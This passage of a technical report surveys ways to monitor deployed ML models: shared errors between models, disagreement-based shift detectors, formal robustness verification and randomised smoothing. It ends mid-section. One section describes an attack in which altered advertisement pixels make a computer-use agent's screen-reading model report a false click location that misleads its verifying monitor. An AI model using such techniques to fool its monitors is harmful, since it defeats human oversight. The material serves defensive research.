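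Machine learning models built to the same specification often also have similar training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

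These figures matter for monitoring because comparing two models raises no alarm when both give the same wrong answer. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of that pattern, since two models that both answer correctly would count as sharing an error wherever the key is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tested a common way to evaluate language models, in which the answers of one model, the judge, replace the answer key. This method uses the disagreement rate d to estimate the error rate a. The estimate is too low whenever the two models give the same wrong answer on more inputs than the judge alone gets wrong. In the tests, the method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, often most of all for models from the same company as the judge. It understated the accuracy of stronger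 models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against real labels.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

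### Measuring the errors that agreement hides

How often two models share an error depends on how accurate they are as well as how similar they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these influences for models that judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

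p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Using a less similar auxiliary model that lowers ρ to 0.26 reduces this to about 8 percent. Using one that is as similar as the original but accepts only 15 percent of false claims has almost the same effect. A more diverse auxiliary model may therefore be no improvement if it is also less accurate.

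Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on five datasets. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with those of probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise true claims from a model's activations. When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time and pairs of probes 9.1 percent. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated than those of the models' answers; the correlation was at least as high. Disagreement between probes still exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors.

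They also found a way to prove, without labels, that some shared errors exist. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose that, out of 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The six contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6 percent. The method misses the shared errors in the other four pairs because the models are consistently wrong there, which can't be distinguished from being consistently right without labels.

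On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent were false. This check works best on models that contradict themselves. A model trained to avoid such contradictions can make just as many shared errors, but the check will detect almost none of them. Gorbett and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so a monitor that reasons before it answers might do better.

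### Attacks that fool both models

An input altered to fool the primary model may also fool the auxiliary model, even if the attacker has no access to the auxiliary model. This is called transfer, and it happens because models with similar training often rely on similar features. In the network-traffic experiment by Ottun and colleagues, for example, inputs altered to fool a neural network also made two tree-based models less accurate.

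Even when an attack transfers from one model to the other, the monitor still raises an alarm if their wrong answers differ, so the attacker needs both models to make the same mistake. An attacker who knows both models can search within the perturbation budget for a change that makes both predict the same chosen wrong class. This is harder than attacking one model but uses the same methods, so a test of the monitor should include attacks on both models at once.

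The danger is greater when the auxiliary model is shown the primary model's answer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by viewing a screen, clicking and typing. In their design, one model writes a complete plan before seeing the screen, and a second model reads the screen and reports where to click. An attacker who controls an advertisement on a web page cannot change the plan, but can mislead the second model into reporting the wrong location. As a defence, an independent model compares the reported location with the screenshot and the original instruction.

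This defence relies on earlier findings that adversarial inputs transfer poorly between diverse models. Foerster and colleagues therefore designed an attack that does not depend on transfer. It changes the pixels of an advertisement so that the screen-reading model returns a false location with a plausible explanation that fits the instruction. That answer can then mislead the verifier, so the attacker does not need an image that fools both models. The verifier could not be misled this way if it had to find the location itself before the answers were compared.

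### Making the models more diverse

The usual reply to this evidence is that engineers should choose models that differ more in their architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections), their training data, or the sensors that supply their inputs.

Using models with different designs reduces shared errors, but only partly. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, pairs from the same company gave matching wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than comparable pairs from different companies, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. Most pairs with neither in common would still match well above the 13 percent expected by chance.

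Gorbett and colleagues found the same limit when they paired models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8. With the other type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the rate of shared acceptance was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. This rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Measuring the actual pair's shared errors on labelled data therefore makes more sense than choosing an auxiliary model by its family.

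Using different training data should help when the models' shared errors come from gaps or mistakes in one dataset. If two road-sign classifiers were both trained without images of snow-covered signs, changing the architecture of one is unlikely to fix the problem, but training it on winter photographs might. The benefit is smaller for language models because their developers use much of the same public text.

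Separate sensors or data sources offer a more basic kind of independence, because an attack on one may not affect the other. A sticker on a speed-limit sign can make every model that uses the car's camera misread the sign, but it does not change the speed limit stored in a digital map. The map can also be out of date, so a disagreement does not show which source is wrong.

The sources also have to be independent of the attacker. Foerster and colleagues considered checking the screen-reading model's answer against the page's underlying structure, which browsers store separately from the image on the screen. But an advertiser can control both the ad's image and its part of that structure. In one of their attacks, a fake cookie notice inside an ad looks genuine in both.

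### Three models voting on traffic signs

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested whether voting protects against attacks. They trained three image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) on the same photographs of German traffic signs. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to evaluate the system.

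In a majority vote, each model has one vote, and if all three differ, AlexNet's answer stands. A weighted vote gives more influence to models that make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Weighted soft voting applies the same weights to the probabilities each model assigns to all the classes, so a model counts for more when it is more confident. The table shows the results without an attack and under projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, with a budget of 0.03.

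| System | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Dangerous mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.16% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 62.20% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the votes with AlexNet, the weakest of the three models, and the gain in accuracy under attack is 15 points, but it is only about 5 points over VGG16, the best single model under attack. The drop in dangerous mistakes is more impressive, from 118 for EfficientNetB0 to 48 for the weighted soft vote. On a second set of signs, the same vote was less than one point more accurate under attack than the best single model. It made 15 dangerous mistakes there, compared with 26 for VGG16, the best single model by that measure.

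Even these smaller gains are uncertain, because the paper does not specify which model the attack targeted in the voting tests. On unaltered images, the weighted vote matches EfficientNetB0 on every reported measure. This would happen if EfficientNetB0 had more than half of the total weight, as it did in an earlier experiment in the same paper, because it would then decide every vote. In that case, the two should also match under attack, but their accuracies are 60.74 and 55.47 percent. The most likely explanation is that the single models and the votes were tested on different altered images, which would make the table's comparison unfair.

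Despite this problem, the results show that training three architectures on the same photographs did not prevent the models from failing together. Their majority vote was wrong on 38 percent of the attacked images, and it can be wrong only if at least two of the three models are wrong. Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer, not how often disagreement would have given a warning, so the detection rate and false alarm rate of a monitor based on disagreement remain unknown.

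### Training models to disagree

An auxiliary model can also reveal whether a batch of inputs has moved away from the training data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a method that trains new models to agree with the known labels on the training data but contradict the primary model on the new inputs. If the new inputs resemble the training data, these goals conflict, because changing the answer for one input also changes it for similar training examples. Disagreeing is easy when the new inputs are unfamiliar, because the training data barely constrain the answers.

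For each new input, the training penalises the auxiliary model by

−(1 / (N − 1)) · Σ log p(c)

where N is the number of classes, p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c, and the sum covers every class except the one that the primary model chose. The penalty falls as probability moves away from that class and spreads over the others. With m new inputs, the method multiplies it by 1/(m + 1). As a rough guide, contradicting the primary model on all m inputs is then worth less than getting one more training example right, so agreement on the training data comes first.

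The Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the primary model. Its score is the share of inputs where at least one of them disagreed with the primary model. To set the threshold, engineers repeat the procedure on 100 batches of familiar data that the primary model was not trained on. They raise an alarm only if the new batch scores higher than 95 percent of these, which gives a false alarm rate of about 5 percent per batch. A second version of the test uses the entropy of the models' averaged predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes.

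With only ten tissue images from a different hospital, the Detectron raised an alarm in 97 percent of trials, compared with 42 percent for the best competing method. With ten patient records from other heart clinics, the Detectron raised an alarm in 24 percent of trials, or 45 percent when it used entropy. Performance had dropped in all the shifts that Ginsberg and colleagues tested, so these results do not show whether the Detectron also raises alarms when a change is harmless.

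Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that the Detectron's penalty can miss possible disagreements when there are more than two classes. Suppose there are five classes, and for some kind of input, agreement carries half as much weight as disagreement. The auxiliary model should then disagree with the primary model. But the total penalty is lowest when the auxiliary model gives one third of the probability to the primary model's class and one sixth to each of the other four, so it still predicts the primary model's class.

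Their alternative penalises only the probability p(y) of the class y that the primary model chose:

−log(1 − p(y))

The remaining two thirds can then go to a single class, which would have the largest share. In 500 repeated tests on heart-disease data with five levels of severity, this raised the AUROC for detecting shifted batches from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten records per batch, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20.

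Trained disagreement can also give an upper limit on the error rate without a known value of b. Engineers search for the model that agrees most with the primary model on old data while disagreeing most on new data, and then calculate

error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data)

plus a margin for the limited sample. The limit holds only if this difference is at least as large for the model they found as it would be for the correct labels. A poor search therefore makes the limit look reassuringly low. Marchant and colleagues compared penalties on 130 combinations of models and shifts, and theirs found the largest difference in almost 80 percent of cases. The resulting limits still failed more often than promised when the required confidence was high. Marchant and colleagues also warn that the assumption behind them may fail when an attacker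 chooses the data.

### Cheaper tests and harmless changes

The Detectron needs the original training data and new rounds of training for every batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both. D3M uses a primary model whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. It draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the primary model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if that share is unusually high compared with batches of familiar data.

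The table gives the average detection rates, in percent, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Source of the new inputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart records from other clinics | 24 / 57 / 82 | 45 / 88 / 100 | 38 / 25 / 69 |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 37 / 54 / 83 | 35 / 56 / 92 | 40 / 45 / 74 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97 / 100 / 96 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 93 / 99 |

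D3M comes close to the Detectron on the images, but the comparison favours D3M. The D3M paper allows a false alarm rate of up to 10 percent, while its Detectron figures are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for 5 percent. The paper also leaves out the entropy version of the Detectron, which did much better on the heart records. D3M's results on those records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50.

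The work on D3M tests both a harmless change and a harmful one. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 performed nearly as well on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) examine harmless changes more thoroughly in *When to Trust a PFN*. Their method, CALD, monitors TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tabular data. These models receive labelled examples along with each new question, so engineers do not have to train them for each task. CALD briefly trains only the final part of the model to stay correct on a small labelled set while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. CALD raises an alarm if the model's error on the labelled set ends up unusually low,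 because this means the two goals did not conflict much.

The researchers tested batches of 128 inputs from 14 datasets, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent on unshifted data. In seven datasets the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which they counted as harmful. With TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99 percent of the time, and the seventh 71 percent of the time. But on two of the seven harmless shifts it raised a false alarm every time, and on a third it did so 58 percent of the time. With TabPFN, it also missed most batches in two harmful shifts.

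The researchers chose one training setting for each dataset using known shifted data, which a real user would not have, but they report that a fixed setting gave similar detection on average. They explain that false alarms are hard to avoid because CALD responds to change anywhere in the inputs, whereas accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the model makes mistakes. The method does not cover adversarial inputs.

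### What the variants cost to run

The overhead of an auxiliary model depends mainly on how often it runs. The first three rows below are illustrative calculations, and the others use the published settings.

| Variant | Extra computation in use | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Second model of equal size on every input | About 100% | Alarms on single inputs, estimates for a stream |
| Three models of equal size voting | About 200% | The same, plus a combined answer |
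| Model ten times as expensive on 1% of inputs | About 10% | Estimates for a stream |
| Detectron | Up to five short training runs per batch | Alarms on batches |
| CALD | 50 training steps on the model's final part per batch | Alarms on batches |
| D3M | Extra samples from the last layer | Alarms on batches |

The models in a vote can run at the same time, but the system has to wait for the slowest one, and a car or phone needs enough memory for all of them. Checking a sample of inputs with a larger model does not delay predictions, because the check can run later. However, a later check cannot stop an individual wrong answer before it takes effect.

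The Detectron also takes a lot of computation to set up. Its 100 calibration rounds can require up to 500 training runs, and engineers have to repeat them for each batch size they want to use. However, Ginsberg and colleagues found that with batches of 100 photographs, each run needed only ten training steps for almost perfect detection. They also found that training for too long made the test worse, because the models eventually learned to contradict the primary model on familiar inputs too. CALD needs 50 calibration rounds but trains only a small part of the model. D3M needs the least computation once in use, but it requires a particular kind of last layer, so a team would have to plan for D3M when training its primary model.

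## Formal specifications for one input: proving a prediction stable

A formal specification must be precise enough for a program to check. For most tasks, engineers can't write one for correctness, because no formula defines, for example, which images show a stop sign. They can instead specify stability, by requiring that small changes to the input leave the model's answer the same. Checking this requires no label or auxiliary model. A successful check proves that none of these changes alters the answer, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed.

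### The formula for local robustness

Researchers call the stability of a single prediction local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in this report's notation is

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here x is the input the model received, and x′ is any altered version of it. The model f gives a score to each class, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. As before, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, usually the largest change to any single number, and ε is the perturbation budget. The formula is hard to check because it must hold for every x′ within that budget, and even a small photograph has far more altered versions than a computer could try.

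A verifier is a program that tries to prove the formula without testing every input within ε of x. For each rival class, it calculates a lower bound on the margin (the predicted class's score minus the rival's) across all these inputs. If the bound is above zero for every rival, none of these inputs can change the prediction. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the three possible results: a proof, a counterexample (an altered input that changes the prediction), or no conclusion. A cautious monitor raises an alarm in the last two cases.

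Running the verifier at the moment of prediction gives a useful guarantee against attacks. Suppose an attacker changed a photograph by at most ε, and the verifier proves that the model's answer is stable within ε of the altered photograph. The original is also within that distance, so the model would have given it the same answer, and the attack did not affect the prediction. This reasoning covers every attack limited to changes of at most ε, including attacks not yet invented.

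### Bounding every neuron

In a typical network, each neuron multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input number and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and two hidden neurons:

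h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  
margin = 2h₁ − h₂

Both neurons output 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 and the first class wins. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Each neuron's output then lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, the result is inconclusive. In general, the interval lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 6ε, which proves stability only for ε below about 0.083.

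But the prediction is stable at ε = 0.1. The calculation combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which can't occur together because one requires x₁ = 0.9 and the other x₁ = 1.1. A better verifier avoids this mistake by keeping each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Both sums stay positive here, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Its lowest value is 0.5 − 4ε, which reaches zero at the true limit, ε = 0.125.

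| ε | Interval bound on the margin | True lowest margin | Monitor using intervals | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No alarm | Stable |
| 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Alarm | Stable |
| 0.15 | −0.4 | −0.1 | Alarm | Unstable, for example at (0.85, 0.65) |

For any ε between 0.083 and 0.125, the monitor raises an alarm even though the prediction is stable. The imprecise calculation causes this false alarm, so retraining the model on more data would be the wrong response.

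Keeping formulas becomes harder when a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative. If the sum lies between −1 and 3, for example, ReLU bends inside that range. The verifier can bound the output between two straight lines, with zero as the lower bound and 0.75 × (sum + 1) as the upper. This is fast, but it loses some precision at each such neuron.

A verifier can also use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. It can split a neuron into its positive and negative cases, so that neither contains a bend, or it can split the input range. In the example with ε = 0.1, splitting the range of x₁ into four equal slices lets interval bounds prove the prediction stable on every slice, with a lowest bound of 0.05. However, the number of cases can double with every unsettled neuron.

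A complete verifier keeps dividing the problem until it has an answer, while an incomplete one may stop without one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that complete verifiers can take exponential time and that incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks.

### A 2020 proposal to check inputs in use

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed running verifiers on the inputs of a deployed model in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. Until then, researchers had mostly used verifiers to evaluate networks on test data. The robustness radius of an input is the largest ε at which its prediction is stable (0.125 in the example). They observed that correctly classified inputs usually have a larger radius than misclassified ones, with or without an attack, so their monitor rejects any input whose radius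 is below a threshold. This takes one check per input, at ε equal to the threshold, whereas finding the radius takes about nine checks at different values of ε.

The first network tested had 100 neurons and recognised handwritten digits. A complete check took 11 seconds on average, which is too slow for most uses. An incomplete check took less than a second. Its estimates of the radius were between 44 and 100 percent of the exact value, except in the cases where it returned zero.

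Liu and colleagues then used incomplete checks on a larger digit classifier with 98.62 percent accuracy. The table shows the percentage of inputs the monitor rejected in each category of 100 inputs. C&W and HopSkipJump are attacks that search for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's prediction.

| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified, no attack | FGSM, budget 0.1 | FGSM, budget 0.05 | C&W | HopSkipJump |
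|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 27 | 48 | 91 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.016 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even without attacks, the monitor with a threshold of 0.010 would lower the error rate from 1.4 percent to about 0.4 percent among the inputs it accepts. Of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the classifier gets about 138 wrong. The monitor would reject about 104 of those along with 296 correctly classified ones, so roughly a quarter of the inputs it rejects would be misclassified.

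The results on attacks are less reassuring than they look, because an attack that seeks the smallest alteration stops just past the boundary between two classes, where the radius is tiny. Attacks that go further past the boundary are harder to detect. In a smaller sample on the same network, altered inputs had an average radius of 0.0032 when FGSM used a budget of 0.05, but 0.0055 when it used 0.1. An attacker who knows about the monitor could look for misclassified inputs with a large radius. The guarantee described earlier doesn't cover these FGSM attacks, because it applies only within the threshold of 0.010, and their budgets were five and ten times as large.

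Liu and colleagues recognised this danger but doubted that such inputs would be easy to find on an accurate network, and they did not test an attack aimed at the monitor. They suggested also checking whether the radii of recent inputs follow a normal distribution, as the radii of correctly classified inputs did on most of their networks. They tested this check together with the threshold on 100 valid and 400 adversarial inputs. When the attacks came in sequence, the combined rule rejected all of them and only three valid inputs. When they shuffled the inputs, it rejected five valid ones on average and apparently let 28 attacks through. The threshold alone, set to 0.014, stopped all the attacks but also rejected 13 valid inputs.

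The method did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 73.66 percent of them correctly. The average radius was 0.0017 both for correct predictions and for FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.1, so a threshold can hardly separate the two groups. Liu and colleagues blamed the network's low accuracy, and noted that more accurate networks used layers that the verifiers of the time couldn't handle.

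### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures their progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, did so for 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

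| Task | Parameters | Time limit per task | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

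The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change, and the transformers involve more complicated arithmetic. The organisers of several benchmarks removed inputs that simple methods could verify, so success rates may be higher on ordinary inputs than on these benchmarks.

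Verification times matter as much as success rates. On the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each, α,β-CROWN usually needed about two seconds, while the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. On CIFAR-100, it typically took around 20 seconds to prove a prediction stable and about one second to find a counterexample. At 20 seconds per proof, checking every image from a camera that takes ten pictures a second would need 200 machines running in parallel. A hospital could more easily wait 20 seconds to check a prediction about a scan.

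Some networks can be checked faster. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack and then computes bounds without branching. It settled 1,551 of the tasks without a graphics processor, including 149 of 150 for a malware classifier. A monitor could start with such a check and use a slower verifier only for the inputs it leaves unsettled. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports a smaller saving from reusing work from earlier checks of the same input, which made finding the robustness radius 1.3 times as fast. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* proposes verifying similar inputs together, but notes that poorly chosen groups can take longer than separate checks. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each decision with earlier ones on similar inputs,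 which avoids verifying the network.

Another obstacle is that many correct predictions are not stable, even in networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for three such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. The fourth column, calculated from the second and third, gives the false alarm rate of a monitor that accepts only proved predictions.

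| Images and ε | Accuracy | Correct and proved stable | Correct predictions that raise an alarm | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 21% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 38% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 33% | 2.4% |

These false alarm rates are far too high for most services. The third column is still useful in a scheduled assessment. Attacks give an upper limit on a model's true accuracy under attack, and proofs give a lower limit, so engineers who use both know how far off their estimate can be.

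### Can the proof itself be wrong?

Verifiers can have bugs. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955. These counts include both invalid counterexamples, which cause unnecessary alarms, and false proofs, which lead the monitor to accept inputs it should have flagged.

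False proofs are also hard to notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may use a better method, or some of its proofs may be false. It gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most inputs with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal faulty verifiers. To catch such faults, the competition includes tasks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

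A correct proof may also apply to a slightly different program from the one in use, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round the result of each calculation. Ladner and colleagues note that the predicted class of an input very close to a boundary can depend on the software and the order of calculations. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring the lower bound on the margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding.

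### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the proof with a statistical argument and works on networks too large for a verifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can only slightly change the share of copies that receive each answer, because the distributions of noisy copies for the original and altered inputs overlap heavily.

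In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how far this protection extends when the noise follows a normal distribution. If the leading class wins with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that marks off a share p of the normal curve. Distance in this formula is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

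Nobody can compute p exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. It picks the most frequently predicted class in a small batch of noisy copies, then uses a larger, separate batch to find a lower bound on p that holds with, say, 99.9 percent confidence. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of result a statistical guarantee because it comes with a stated chance of error.

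The amount of computation depends on the number of copies. The calculation below uses σ = 0.25 and assumes the best case, in which the model gives every copy the same label.

| Noisy copies | p is at least | Guaranteed radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 takes 100 times as much computation per prediction but increases the radius by only about half. On a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second, the larger sample takes 100 seconds. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 0.95 covers changing every number by about 4.4/255 at once, as well as changing a few pixels by much more.

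Ben Braiek and Khomh list randomised smoothing among methods for making models more robust, and using it requires changing the system. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original model's answer, so the system must act on the vote. The model also has to classify noisy images well, which usually requires training on them. More noise extends the radius but hides details that the model needs. RoMA also has the model classify random variations of an input, but it estimates how often a typical change alters the answer, while smoothing's guarantee covers even the worst change within the radius.

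### From "proved stable" to "safe to use"

A stable prediction can be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is stable at any ε. Defenders of runtime verification treat stability only as evidence, and argue that errors tend to be less stable than correct answers. Results from the digit classifier support this, since rejecting unstable inputs removed three quarters of its ordinary errors. But the other quarter passed as stable, and the results on photographs show that the difference in radius can be too small to help under attack. Before relying on this evidence, a team has to measure how many errors a given threshold catches on its own labelled data.

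Inputs unlike the training data can be even more stable than familiar ones. In the two-neuron example, suppose all training inputs were between 0 and 1, and the network then receives (10, 0). The margin there is 11, and the prediction is stable up to ε = 2.75, which is 22 times the limit for the original input. The network has extended a straight line into a region where it has no data. Liu and colleagues excluded inputs that belong to no class from their analysis. The usual reply is that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate task, which Ben Braiek and Khomh describe as a way to find the limits within which a model's learned patterns apply. That is reasonable, but the usefulness of a stability proof then depends on how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

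The opposite problem affects legitimate inputs near a boundary between classes. Any sensible classifier will be unstable on a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. It is reasonable to have a person review a few ambiguous digits, as defenders argue, but that doesn't justify the alarms that 21 percent of correct CIFAR-10 predictions would raise at ε = 2/255, a change that people can barely see. Slow verification explains only some of these alarms. Even if every undecided case was a correct prediction, real counterexamples must account for at least 10.9 of the 17.5 percentage points between accuracy and proved accuracy. Most of the alarms therefore reflect weaknesses in the network, and staff would have to review many images that look clear to them.

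Finally, ε may not match the changes that occur in use. The sunglasses that defeat a face detector change some pixels by far more than 2/255, and so does a sticker, a shadow or a slight rotation. Increasing ε enough to cover these changes would also admit images that no camera could produce, and almost no prediction would pass.

Defenders reply that engineers can specify other sets of changes, and several VNN-COMP benchmarks do. One uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN settled all 72 tasks, 64 of them with proofs. Such a proof covers only the slants that the second network can produce. Another benchmark covers small camera movements in a room, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 predictions stable. However, the example movement in its description is a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a robot's camera would shake.

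A third benchmark applies the idea to text. For each sentence, its designers generated variations with the same meaning, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof covers only the box, and a new phrasing of the same request may fall outside it.

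## Formal specifications for a run of inputs: consistency, timing and rules

Engineers can write requirements for a run, which is the sequence of inputs that a deployed model has received and the outputs it has given. A program can check these requirements using only the recorded inputs and outputs, so the size of the model hardly matters. Unlike a verifier, which covers altered inputs that may never arrive, this check proves nothing about inputs that have not arrived yet.

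### Similar inputs with different outputs

Gupta and colleagues propose a requirement called runtime input-output robustness. It says that no two inputs in a run may be close together while their outputs are far apart. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs z₁, …, zₙ, the requirement is

for every i and j: if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then D(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ

Here d is the distance between two inputs, D is the distance between two outputs, and δ is the largest output distance the requirement allows. For a classifier, engineers can treat any two different labels as too far apart, so inputs within ε of each other must get the same label. The same formula can express a fairness requirement if the inputs are loan applications and the outputs are decisions.

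The two-neuron network from the verification example breaks this requirement in the following run, where ε = 0.1 and distance is the largest change to either number.

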